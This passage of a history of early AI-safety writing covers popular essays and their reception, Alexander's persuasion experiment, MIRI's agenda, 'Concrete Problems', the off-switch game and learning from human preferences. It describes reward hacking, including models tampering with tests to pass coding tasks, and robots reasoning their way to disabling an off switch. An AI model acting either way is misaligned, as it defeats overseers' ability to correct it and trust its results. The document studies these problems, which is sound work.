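The series spread quickly. On 4 February, Kottke (2015) recommended it to readers of his popular blog in *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention*. On LessWrong, *New, Brief Popular-Level Introduction to AI Risks and Superintelligence* described the first part as clear and "appropriately urgent", without paranoia. The Future of Life Institute also promoted the series, which Guan (2015) called "a perfect primer for the layperson" in *Wait But Why*, a post on the institute's site. In January 2018 Y Combinator wrote that people had read Urban's posts on AI, Musk and the Fermi paradox millions of times, but gave no separate figure for the AI series.

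Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, counted Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg among the blog's fans. Urban began a series about Musk in 2015 and worked with him on a post about SpaceX's plan to colonise Mars. The connection gave Urban access to the most famous person then warning about AI. Musk had been giving those warnings since the previous summer, so Urban's posts did not cause his concern.

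Urban's best evidence of influence was a conversation at MIT in which two students told him they had chosen their careers, one at SpaceX and the other in AI, because of his posts. He estimated this added up to 120 years of human effort on important things. But he wanted people to work on AI safety, and a student who goes into AI may instead spend a career making it more capable.

### Muehlhauser's corrections

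Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, generally agreed with the series and thought it was probably among the most-read introductions since Kurzweil's book a decade earlier. But *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2015) quotes about thirty passages and comments on each. The table lists the statements he thought were false or thought hardly any specialist would accept.

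| Urban's statement | Muehlhauser's correction |
|---|---|
| Scientists had emulated a flatworm's brain | They had not |
| The human brain has 100 billion neurons | It has about 86 billion |
| The human brain is the most complex object in the known universe | An African elephant's brain has three times as many neurons |
| Translation is very easy for computers | Billions of dollars had not produced a program as good as a mid-level human translator |
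| Optimists expect to reverse-engineer the brain by 2030 | Practically no neuroscientist would agree |
| Kurzweil expects advanced nanotechnology by the 2020s | Practically no nanotechnologist would agree |
| Kurzweil's critics mostly accept that his predictions are possible | Other futurists do, but most AI scientists probably would not |
| Most models for reaching AGI have the AI improve itself | Human engineers would do most of the work until shortly before AGI |
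| Many groups are trying to build AI that improves itself | Almost nobody was working on the kind that could cause an intelligence explosion |

Some of these hardly matter. Urban's argument doesn't depend on the number of neurons, and the elephant is a poor counterexample anyway, because neuron count is only one measure of complexity.

The worm matters more, because Urban used it to make emulating a human brain seem close. He suggested that if scientists had emulated a worm's brain, they might soon emulate an ant's, and then a mouse's. In *Gizmodo*'s copy, the sentence reads that people have "not yet just recently been able to" emulate the worm, apparently an unfinished correction. The claim that people have "conquered the tiny worm brain" still appears two sentences later.

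Several of the other errors came from Urban's trust in Kurzweil. Urban wrote that Kurzweil's predictions had a pretty good record, and linked to an article that put their accuracy at 86 per cent. Muehlhauser pointed out that Kurzweil had graded his own predictions, and that independent graders gave him a much lower score. Muehlhauser still guessed that the record was fairly impressive.

Other passages were simplifications. Urban wrote that each advance in narrow AI adds a brick to the road to AGI, but Muehlhauser expected most such methods to be dead ends. Urban also wrote that AGI needs as much computing power as a brain, but a better design might need far less. The claim that progress has been speeding up may be true of computing but not of energy or transport. The 90-minute leap to superintelligence left out the time an AI would need to learn from the physical world, where even a one-second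 experiment is slow for a computer.

Muehlhauser also objected to Urban's statement that Turry "turned Unfriendly". In the usual sense of the term, an AI that becomes dangerous was unfriendly all along but had been too weak to do harm. Urban said much the same later in the post, but a reader who remembered only the earlier sentence would think that Turry's goal had changed, when the argument is that it stayed the same.

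Urban's most important simplification was that an AI's motivation is "whatever we programmed its motivation to be". Muehlhauser replied that most AI programs had no overall goal, and that Siri, as far as he could tell, followed a long list of rules. But he expected goals to become more important as machines became more autonomous, because nobody can write a rule for every situation.

Muehlhauser ended by moving from correcting Urban to arguing for MIRI's research. He imagined a security expert who is given three years to make Microsoft Windows impossible to hack. The expert says it can't be done, because Windows was never designed for that, and succeeds only by starting from a different system that other teams had spent decades making secure. Muehlhauser suspected that most AGI designs would also be impossible to make safe afterwards. In October 2017 he added a footnote saying that some people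 who had thought about the problem for longer were more optimistic.

One of his corrections has held up less well than the text it corrected. He thought neural networks were probably a poor example of the brain-inspired ideas that AGI would need, but today's most capable AI systems are neural networks.

### An FAQ and two talks

Three introductions from 2016 each added something to Urban's. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, organised *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) around a sceptic's questions, so a reader with a particular objection could go straight to it. The first question was whether the subject was just science fiction, and Alexander answered that Google had paid $400 million for DeepMind and promised to set up an ethics board. He then explained why obvious remedies, such as switching the machine off or giving it simple rules, might each fail.

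Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and popular author, gave a TED talk that June called "Can we build AI without losing control over it?". He assumed that intelligence is information processing in a physical system, that people will go on improving their machines, and that human intelligence is nowhere near the maximum. His argument did not depend on a predicted date or a theory of takeoff. He asked his audience to imagine a machine no smarter than a team of researchers at a top university but a million times faster, which would do about 20,000 years of their work in a week. Because his assumptions imply only that a machine would far surpass people, Harris argued that it could harm them by using a comparison with ants, much like the Future of Life Institute's anthill.

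Yudkowsky's talk "AI Alignment: Why It's Hard, and Where to Start", given at Stanford in May 2016, was for people comfortable with some mathematics. He used the example of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. If a robot scores 1 when the cauldron is full and 0 when it isn't, its expected score is the probability that the cauldron is full. Even when that probability is 99.9 per cent, another bucket might raise it to 99.99, so the robot keeps pouring. It floods the workshop because its score doesn't penalise flooding.

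An off switch does not solve this, because the robot expects a lower score if someone presses it and so has a reason to prevent that. If its makers try to fix this by making shutdown worth more than a full cauldron, the robot has a reason to get itself shut down. Urban had presented the difficulty as choosing the right goal, while Yudkowsky showed that even a trivial goal leads to unsolved technical problems. But his examples assume a machine that maximises a fixed score, an assumption Muehlhauser had questioned.

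### Testing the essays on readers

Before promoting his own essay, Alexander wanted to know whether other people's were better and whether persuasive essays work at all. On 22 September 2016, in Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment*, he invited anyone to read an essay and answer questions, and particularly welcomed people who thought AI risk was stupid. About three thousand people took part, according to *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*. One commenter gave the exact figures as 3,627 in the first round and 2,347 in a follow-up a month later.

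The last digit of a participant's date of birth decided the essay:

- 0 or 1: "The Road to Superintelligence", the first part of Urban's series
- 2 or 3: a draft of Alexander's own FAQ
- 4 or 5: "Russell, Bostrom, and the Risk of AI" by Lyle Cantor
- 6 or 7: "Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence" by Michael Cohen
- 8 or 9: "Maybe We Do Not Live in a Simulation" by the physicist Sean Carroll, as a placebo

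Alexander removed the authors' names, and only about a tenth of readers were fairly sure who had written the piece they read. Seventy per cent of readers said they finished it. About half answered the questions both before and after reading. The others answered only afterwards, in case people remembered their earlier answers and adjusted them to please Alexander. Both halves gave similar results.

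The main question, chosen in advance, was how concerned people were about AI risk on a scale from 1 to 10. Concern rose by an average of 0.5 points. The four AI essays did not differ significantly from one another, but together they raised concern significantly more than the placebo did. Alexander also asked about separate steps of the argument and scored those answers on the same scale.

| How likely is it that... | Before | After |
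|---|---|---|
| people invent human-level AI before 2100? | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| human-level AI becomes superintelligent within 30 years? | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| human-level AI becomes superintelligent within 1 year? | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| a superintelligent AI turns hostile? | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| a hostile superintelligence defeats humanity? | 6.8 | 7.1 |

A month later, about two-thirds of the increase in concern remained, and readers of each AI essay were still significantly more concerned than the placebo group.

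Alexander's experiment had a comparison group, which makes it stronger evidence than most claims about the influence of these texts have. But the rise of 0.5 points probably overstates the essays' effect. Another commenter analysed Alexander's data and found that between 62 and 64 per cent of the readers of each AI essay had become more concerned, but so had 50 per cent of the placebo group. Answering questions about AI risk, or wanting to be agreeable, may explain much of the change.

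The placebo, Carroll's essay, may also have lowered some readers' scores, which would have made the AI essays look better by comparison. One participant said it had given her a new reason to doubt that people could simulate human-level intelligence.

The near-tie between the essays is odd because they argued for different things. Urban's first part stops before Turry and nearly all of the case that AI would be dangerous, yet it raised concern about as much as the other essays did. A commenter suggested that reading any essay on AI risk makes the subject more prominent to people, whatever the essay argues. The results fit that explanation well, though the data were too noisy to rule out modest differences between the essays' effects.

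The sample was a larger problem. The participants read Alexander's blog, and many admired him. One asked whether someone "less beloved" would get the same result. Only about 2 per cent had never heard of the debate, while 60 per cent knew it at least fairly well. Concern rose by 0.8 points among the 38 per cent who knew only a little, which suggests that the essays could persuade newcomers. But even these participants already read a blog that often discussed the subject and had volunteered to read more about it. About a third of all participants also skipped the follow-up.

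Alexander concluded that trying to persuade people might have a "modest but useful effect". He suggested sending them Urban's essay, while warning that he might be reading too much into noise. A later pilot test by Wilson had a much more dramatic result, with 79 per cent of participants saying they had become more concerned after about three minutes with material on catastrophic AI risks. But the participants were judging their own change of mind, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with a placebo group.

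### Good explanations and lasting errors

Alexander's experiment compared whole essays, so it can't show which of Urban's devices worked. Turry was probably the most useful. Newspapers had illustrated the danger with armed robots, but Urban told readers that nobody warning about AI meant a machine that turns evil. He asked them to imagine a spider far more intelligent than a person, which would still be a spider and have no reason to feel empathy. Muehlhauser, who was tired of explaining this even to AI scientists, thanked him.

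The example of a machine with one trivial goal also confused people. A commenter on Alexander's first post asked why anyone would teach psychology and hacking to a machine that makes paperclips. Another replied that a general intelligence is meant to draw on many fields, and was told that such a machine would surely have more than one task. Both sides were arguing about the single trivial goal, which had made the example memorable but had little to do with how companies would build AI.

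Urban's line about programmed motivation did more lasting harm, because it led readers to think that the danger lies in a badly worded command and that a careful enough programmer could avoid it by writing a better one. Nobody writes a language model's goals in code, and a reader who learned the subject from the Turry story could easily conclude that the problem is solved once a chatbot understands what people mean.

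Urban's staircase of animals and the short step from the village idiot to Einstein treat intelligence as a single quantity. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* challenges that picture and notes that if nobody can rank minds on one scale, intelligence can't be what grows exponentially. Alexander had used the same picture in his FAQ and supported it with the history of Go. In 1997 the best program needed an 11-stone handicap to beat an 11-year-old. In September 2015 still no program had beaten a professional without a handicap, but by March 2016 one had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

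That last stretch was very fast, but progress from a child's level to a champion's took 19 years, which is a long time to stay within the human range. Alexander himself reopened the question in Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), after Katja Grace had pointed out that chess programs took decades to get from beating the worst human players to beating the best.

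Urban's balance beam also influenced readers. Mike Industries' *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2016) described the likeliest outcomes as "startlingly binary: extinction or immortality". Urban had encouraged that view, though the survey he quoted gave a roughly neutral outcome a 17 per cent chance on average. He also wrote that the median expert expected superintelligence in 2060. He had reached that date by adding his own guess of twenty years to the survey's median for AGI, 2040. He explained this when he first gave the date, but later in the same post he presented it as the experts' own.

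LessWrong's copy of the *Superintelligence FAQ* now has an editor's note warning that the FAQ is several years out of date and does not cover systems like GPT-4. Urban's second part still has no such note at the top.

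## Technical papers that recast the problem for machine learning researchers

Urban, Alexander and Harris wrote for general readers. AI researchers needed problems they could work on, stated in terms they already used, and several groups tried to supply these between December 2014 and June 2017. The earliest attempt was the most ambitious but won over the fewest researchers.

### MIRI's agent foundations agenda

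MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* announced the agenda on 23 December 2014, less than two weeks before the Puerto Rico meeting. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set three challenges. Researchers would have to design an agent (a system that acts to achieve a goal) that reliably pursues the goal people give it, and specify a goal that is actually good. The agent would also have to help its programmers correct it, because early versions would certainly contain mistakes.

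Most of the agenda concerns the first challenge. Soares and Fallenstein illustrated it with an experiment in which a program evolved electronic circuits to find one that would oscillate. The program produced a circuit that used the tracks on its own board as a makeshift radio to amplify signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features the designers thought relevant could not have produced that solution. Soares and Fallenstein thought that a superintelligence would find much stranger solutions, so good behaviour in tests would not be enough, and people would also need a formal understanding of why the system should work outside them.

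They explained what they meant by comparing AI with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which is to set out every possible continuation as a branching tree and work backwards from the endings. No computer can build the whole tree, but a programmer who understands it knows what a practical shortcut is meant to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the same kind of understanding for general intelligence, and proposed work on four topics:

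- Realistic world models: how an agent should learn about a world that contains the agent itself. Existing theories placed the agent outside the world, exchanging signals with it.
- Decision theory: what an ideal procedure for making choices would be.
- Logical uncertainty: how to reason about facts that follow from what one knows but take too long to work out, such as a distant digit of pi.
- Vingean reflection, named after Vernor Vinge: how an agent can reason reliably about another agent more intelligent than itself.

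Even a simple goal raises hard questions. Suppose an agent's goal is to make as much diamond as possible, and its programmers define diamond by its arrangement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model of physics, it needs a way to identify diamond in the new model, and nobody had a general method for that.

Few machine learning researchers took up the agenda, partly because of how Soares and Fallenstein chose its topics. They wanted "uncrowded" problems that ordinary AI research might never solve, and left out program verification mainly because many people already studied it. This was a sensible way to avoid duplicating work, but it left most AI researchers without the background or a professional reason to join in. Researchers were also shifting their work to neural networks, which none of the four topics required.

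Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's research in 2016 before deciding on a grant, and its review is the best record of what qualified outsiders thought of the work. MIRI submitted five of its best recent results, which four technical advisers and eight academics assessed between them. They found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with one notable exception. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They also strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within twenty years. Open Philanthropy added that MIRI's undiplomatic manner had made some mainstream researchers dismiss alignment, or avoid it for fear of being associated with MIRI.

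There are two reasons to be careful with this verdict. MIRI had predicted that, without much more discussion, the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not MIRI had made progress. And all four advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei, had co-written a competing agenda. But later events have supported their main doubt, because today's most capable systems came from deep learning.

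MIRI was already hedging in May 2016, when it announced a second agenda, in which Taylor and colleagues (2016) described eight research areas for advanced machine learning systems. MIRI (2024) says it moved its main effort to engineering-heavy research in 2017 and later to policy and communications. In a personal comment on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, one employee still called the agent foundations work "a slam dunk at the time" and said many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency.

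### Concrete Problems in AI Safety

The competing agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* by Amodei, Olah and four colleagues, came out in June 2016. The six worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and Amodei and Olah later co-founded Anthropic. The paper is about accidents, which it defines as cases where a designer has a certain task in mind but the system built for it produces "harmful and unexpected results". This definition covers both a superintelligence that misunderstands its purpose and a faulty industrial controller.

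"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, describes five research problems concerning accidents in AI systems. It illustrates each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot and proposes experiments that researchers could run immediately. Most of its examples involve reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. The formula for the reward is the program's objective function, and accidents can arise from this function or from the learning process.

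| Problem | What the cleaning robot might do | A proposed experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest route | Have an agent move a block past vases that nobody has told it to avoid |
| Reward hacking | Shut off its vision so that it sees no mess | Give an agent the means to distort its own perceptions |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a stray phone because nobody has time to check every item | Show an agent its reward in only a tenth of its attempts |
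| Safe exploration | Try out a wet mop on an electrical socket | Build a set of toy worlds with varied but predictable dangers |
| Distributional shift | Wash an office pet with soap, having never met one | Train a speech system to recognise when noise or an accent has made it unreliable |

The first two problems arise when the objective function is wrong. Oversight is a problem when the objective is right but takes too many resources to check often. The last two can arise even when the objective is right, because of what the system does while learning or what it has failed to learn.

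Side effects are difficult to prevent because nobody can list everything a robot might damage. A designer could penalise the robot for any change to its surroundings, but then it would have a reason to stop other people from changing them too. The designer could instead compare what happens with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but if the robot is carrying a heavy box, suddenly doing nothing means dropping it. A third idea is to penalise the robot for being in a position to do damage, using a measure from information theory called empowerment. But empowerment measures how many distinct outcomes an agent can choose between, so a button that cuts the power to a million houses counts as only one bit. A robot that minimised empowerment might also smash a vase to remove the option of breaking it later.

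A system is reward hacking when it scores well on the measure it is trained on without doing what the measure was meant to capture. Amodei and colleagues linked this to Goodhart's law, an idea from economics that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. A cleaning robot might normally clean more when it uses more bleach, but if its designers reward it for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain. They also cited the experiment with the circuit that became a radio, which Soares and Fallenstein had used to argue that people need a theory before they can trust a powerful system. Amodei and colleagues treated it as one of many recorded cases of a fault that researchers could reproduce and study.

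"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) suggested mostly ordinary machine learning techniques as defences against reward hacking. Designers could combine several rewards, cap the total, or train a second system to search for behaviour that scores well but that a person would reject. They could also plant a loophole as a tripwire and stop any agent that used it. The paper acknowledged that none of these was a full solution. Capping the reward, for example, would not stop a cleaning robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing a mess.

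### What the accident framing gained and left out

Amodei and colleagues explained that they avoided Bostrom's examples because "extreme scenarios" about superintelligence were unnecessary for a productive discussion of accidents and could make it needlessly speculative and imprecise. A researcher could therefore work on side effects without holding any view about AGI, and could publish the results where colleagues would read them. The 2015 research priorities document had also put the subject under engineering headings, but it discussed accidents only briefly. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was more useful to someone choosing a project, because it described what to build and what would count as progress. Shane Legg of DeepMind, Peter Norvig of Google and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI gave detailed comments on it, so the subject now had the attention of senior people in the field.

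"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" set aside misuse, listing it with privacy, fairness, security, transparency and economic policy as urgent topics that other people were studying. A 2018 report on malicious uses of AI later covered it at length. The paper also left out competition. Its cleaning robot has careful designers and no rival product. In Urban's story, the engineers connect Turry to the internet because competitors are close behind, and better reward design would not have removed that pressure.

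A larger omission was any sustained discussion of failures that nobody could repair. Amodei and colleagues noted that developers could often fix faults in simple systems as they went along, without much harm. Bostrom had argued that this would stop being true. The paper touches on his worry in two brief remarks, that an agent may have a reason to coerce or harm a person who supplies its reward, and that a capable enough agent might recognise a tripwire and avoid it. But a reader could easily finish the paper without learning that some people thought such failures could end in extinction.

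Four years later, Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, wrote that they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. They thought this was partly because most of the relevant work also applied to smaller problems, so researchers explained it in terms of those. They considered this overlap an advantage, but warned that a technique that works on present systems and fails on more powerful ones could give people a false sense of security. How useful the accident framing was therefore depends on how many solutions carry over to more powerful systems, because if few do, many of the researchers it recruited were working on the wrong version of the problem.

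### Russell's proposal and the off-switch game

Stuart Russell addressed the problem of control by changing what an intelligent machine should aim to do. In the standard account, which his own textbook taught, designers give a machine an objective, which it pursues as well as it can. Omohundro had argued in 2008 that such a machine has a reason to preserve itself, because it can't reach its objective once someone has switched it off. Russell put this as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". He proposed that a machine should instead aim to satisfy human preferences while being uncertain what they are, and should treat people's behaviour as evidence of those preferences.

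*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) tested this idea with a simple game-theoretic model. A robot is considering an action that may be good or bad for a human. It can act at once, bypassing the off switch. It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0. Or it can announce its plan and wait for the human to allow the action or switch it off.

Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and that the human knows which. The expected values are:

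- Act at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- Switch itself off: 0
- Let the human decide: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is best because the human will stop the action exactly when it would do harm. The robot gains 4 compared with acting at once, which is the value of the information in the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the human always chooses correctly by her own preferences, the robot never loses by leaving the off switch alone, and it gains whenever it is unsure whether the action would help or harm.

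The gain from waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If it puts the probability of a good outcome at 0.99, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting 9.9, so it gains only 0.1. At complete certainty it gains nothing, and if the human might make a mistake, the robot calculates that disabling the switch is better.

Extending the example shows how much human error the robot will accept. Suppose the human makes the right decision with probability q, whether the action is good or bad. At the original odds, waiting is worth 10q − 4, which beats the 2 from acting only if q is above 0.6. When the robot is 99 per cent confident, q has to be above 0.99. The robot therefore defers only while it trusts the human's judgment more than its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but there too the robot has less reason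 to defer when it is more confident or the human is more error-prone. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise describes the result as a fine balance.

A robot is sometimes right not to defer to a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. A robot that is just as confident but mistaken is dangerous. Designers can't avoid this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be useless, and it loses more value when it has more actions to choose from. The off-switch game also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn about her preferences in another way, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide for itself.

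"The Off-Switch Game" identified conditions under which a machine has a reason to accept correction, which was progress on a question people had mostly argued about informally. It did not show how to build a machine that meets those conditions. A capable machine would also learn a great deal about people, so its uncertainty about what they want would tend to fall, and its incentive to accept correction would weaken.

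### Learning from human preferences

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which OpenAI and DeepMind published together in June, was the most consequential result of this work. The team included Christiano and Amodei, who had both co-written *Concrete Problems*, as well as Legg and Jan Leike, who now worked at DeepMind. The paper started from the fact that people can often recognise good behaviour that they can neither define nor demonstrate. For example, nobody knows how to write a formula that rewards a robot for scrambling an egg properly.

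Their method runs three processes at the same time:

1. An agent tries things out in a simulated world, such as a video game.
2. A person watches pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better of each pair.
3. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices, and the agent trains to maximise the reward it predicts.

The reward model gives each clip a total score. If the scores of two clips are R₁ and R₂, the model's probability that a person prefers the first is:

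P = e^R₁ ÷ (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

Two options with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73 per cent, and a lead of three raises it to 95. Chess ratings similarly convert a difference in points into a chance of winning. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted choices match the real ones as closely as possible.

In the best-known experiment, a simulated robot called Hopper learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat, using about 900 comparisons given in less than an hour. Another simulated robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons.

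Christiano and colleagues measured performance on tasks that already had a score, which they hid from the agent. On eight simulated robotics tasks, an agent trained on 700 comparisons nearly matched one trained on the real score. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed. With 5,500 human comparisons, the agent did better than one trained on the real score in the driving game *Enduro*, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking, but it never beat the first level of *Q\*bert*. Overall, the agent needed human feedback on less than 1 per cent of its interactions. Five thousand comparisons took about five hours and would have cost about $36 at the American minimum wage, not much more than the $25 of computing for an Atari run.

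"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" addressed two of the five problems. Its method reduced the human time that oversight required, and it removed the need to write down a reward that an agent could exploit. But an agent can exploit a learned reward too. When people gave all their comparisons at the beginning of training, an agent playing *Pong* sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the same volley went on endlessly. The paper concluded that people have to keep giving feedback as the agent's behaviour changes.

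Christiano and colleagues noted that their method could be seen as a case of the cooperative framework behind Russell's proposal. The method kept the idea of learning what people want, but much less of the idea of deferring to them. The system trained several reward models and used their disagreements to choose which clips to show people, but the agent maximised the models' average, which gave it no reason to leave an off switch alone.

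OpenAI later applied the same basic method to language models, with people comparing written answers instead of video clips, and used it to train ChatGPT. A weakness of the method is that it rewards whatever the judges prefer, and people can prefer an answer that flatters them or sounds more certain than it should. Besides making AI safer, the method helped turn language models into products that millions of people wanted to use. Christiano and colleagues had written that overcoming the need for a well-defined reward would greatly expand the reach of machine learning.

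### Signs of uptake

The 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues cites Bostrom, Russell and *Concrete Problems* together as sources of recent concern about misaligned objectives. These citations show a connection between the public argument and the research, but not that the research depended on the argument. Other groups had been training agents on human ratings and comparisons since at least 2011, and Christiano and colleagues mainly added scale. Someone might have scaled up the method anyway, to make robots easier to train.

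The funding provides firmer evidence. *Concrete Problems* acknowledges that a grant from the Future of Life Institute's first round supported Christiano, and the institute also helped fund the off-switch paper. So the Puerto Rico meeting led, through Musk's gift, to funding for at least two of these papers, though their authors might have found money elsewhere.

By 2017 both OpenAI and DeepMind had safety teams, and DeepMind had published its own list of problems along with a set of small test worlds called AI Safety Gridworlds. In one, an agent has to reach a destination without changing its surroundings in a way it can't reverse, which is close to the vase experiment Amodei and colleagues had proposed. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls *Concrete Problems* a "landmark paper" and reports that one later technique avoided side effects "to some degree" by treating the designer's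 reward as incomplete.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) found that the field had grown significantly since the last extensive survey in 2014. They presented the review at a leading general AI conference, and mentioned that Stanford now had a course on AI safety. They compared the main research agendas and found that several groups had turned "lofty" problems about AGI into concrete machine learning problems. For instance, MIRI's question of how to specify values became the problems of side effects and reward gaming at OpenAI and DeepMind. They noted that the connection to AGI had "all but vanished" in one agenda from Berkeley.

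The five problems remained a standard way to divide the subject. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still used them, alongside a broader list from 2022 that added monitoring and effects on society. In 2026 all five are still open, though in different forms. Safe exploration is less pressing for language models than for robots because language models do most of their trial and error on isolated computers. Distributional shift persists in models that give confident wrong answers to unfamiliar questions. Side effects now include changes an agent may make to files and accounts while doing something else, and oversight has become harder as AI produces work that few people can check.

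Reward hacking, once a thought experiment, is now a fault that testers routinely measure. Companies train models on programming tasks that software grades automatically, and a model can pass by tampering with the test instead of fixing the program. The rate of cheating varies widely between leading models, which suggests that developers can reduce it substantially, but no developer has eliminated it.

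## Business leaders and funders: OpenAI and Open Philanthropy

By 2017 OpenAI had a safety team and Open Philanthropy was funding alignment research. Both had taken up the subject partly because of people who had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Sam Altman recommended the book ten months before he helped found OpenAI. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, wrote that the book and its reception had done more than anything else to change his mind about AI risk. Altman wrote his emails during the events, and Karnofsky wrote his account soon after, so both are better evidence than recollections from a decade later. But both may be biased, because Altman was trying to win Musk's support and Karnofsky was defending how he gave away other people's money.

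### Altman's case for fear and regulation

In February 2015, Altman was president of the start-up investor Y Combinator and did not yet have an AI company. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman (2015) called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to appear, but unlikely to kill everyone.

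Altman expected such a machine to be indifferent rather than malicious. It would pursue some other goal, and most goals could make use of resources that people need. He wrote that people wash their hands because they don't want bacteria to get in the way of their plans, not because they wish bacteria ill. This is a brief version of Bostrom's idea of instrumental convergence, and Altman called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the topic. He added that, in his own experience, programs in Stanford's AI lab had often achieved their goals in ways nobody predicted.

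He was much vaguer about timing. Progress might look slow and then "go vertical", or be so gradual that people barely noticed it, and he could not choose between ten years and a hundred. He also suggested that human intelligence might come from a few algorithms with a lot of computing power, in which case researchers might be "one algorithm away". That possibility was worrying, but it also gave some reason to think that a small, well-funded team could succeed.

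The second post was about regulation. Bostrom would tell the *Financial Times* a year later that regulation was premature, but Altman wanted the United States to create a new agency for it and other governments to pass similar rules. He made five proposals:

- Regulators should look for groups that are close to building such a machine, and companies should periodically show them what their systems can do.
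- Past a certain point, developers should work only on computers with no network connection, approve each round of self-improvement by hand, and let outsiders review parts of the code.
- The first superhuman machine should have rules against harming humanity. It should detect rival projects but take no action against them, and otherwise have no effect on the world.
- Groups that comply should get plenty of research funding, especially for safety.
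- Governments should plan for living with such machines in the long run, perhaps by merging people with them.

Altman admitted that nobody knew how to give a machine such rules. He also doubted that the safeguards would stop anything except accidental errors, because people would always be the weak link. He was less worried that regulation would let another country take the lead, since he thought American companies were too far ahead.

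Altman wrote that regulation would ideally slow down "the bad guys" and speed up "the good guys". Readers who saw themselves as the good guys could take this as encouragement to build advanced AI, and within three months Altman was proposing to build it.

### The founding of OpenAI

Much of the founders' correspondence became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". He added that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a non-profit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would earn start-up pay if they succeeded. He promised to support all regulation "aggressively". Musk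 replied that evening that it was probably worth a conversation.

Even if Altman is right that nobody can stop AI, another laboratory helps only if it is more careful than its rivals and does not make them hurry. His email does not discuss how Google might react.

On 24 June Altman set out a plan for the laboratory, which would try to build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", with safety as "a first-class requirement". He proposed a board of five: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Open Philanthropy's main donor. These five would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when that wasn't obvious. Regulation had been Altman's main proposal in February, but he now wanted to wait until the laboratory was under way before releasing a letter on it that he and Musk had evidently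 discussed. He offered to leave Musk's name off the letter. Musk answered, "Agree on all".

In an email of 20 November 2015, Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity (OpenAI, 2024). Musk replied about the structure, suggesting that an ordinary company with a parallel non-profit would probably be better. Two days later he urged the founders to announce a commitment of $1 billion, because $100 million would sound "hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He promised to cover whatever others did not provide.

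OpenAI announced its founding as a non-profit on 11 December 2015. The billion dollars behind it was a pledge, though Campos and Schiff describe it as a donation in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a history of the field's funding. Musk gave about $38 million between December 2015 and May 2017, according to Ortutay's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (2026).

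On the morning of the announcement, before it was out, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's recruits "massive counteroffers", and proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk told the new staff that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin". Two months later he wrote that DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress.

### Musk's testimony and the verdict

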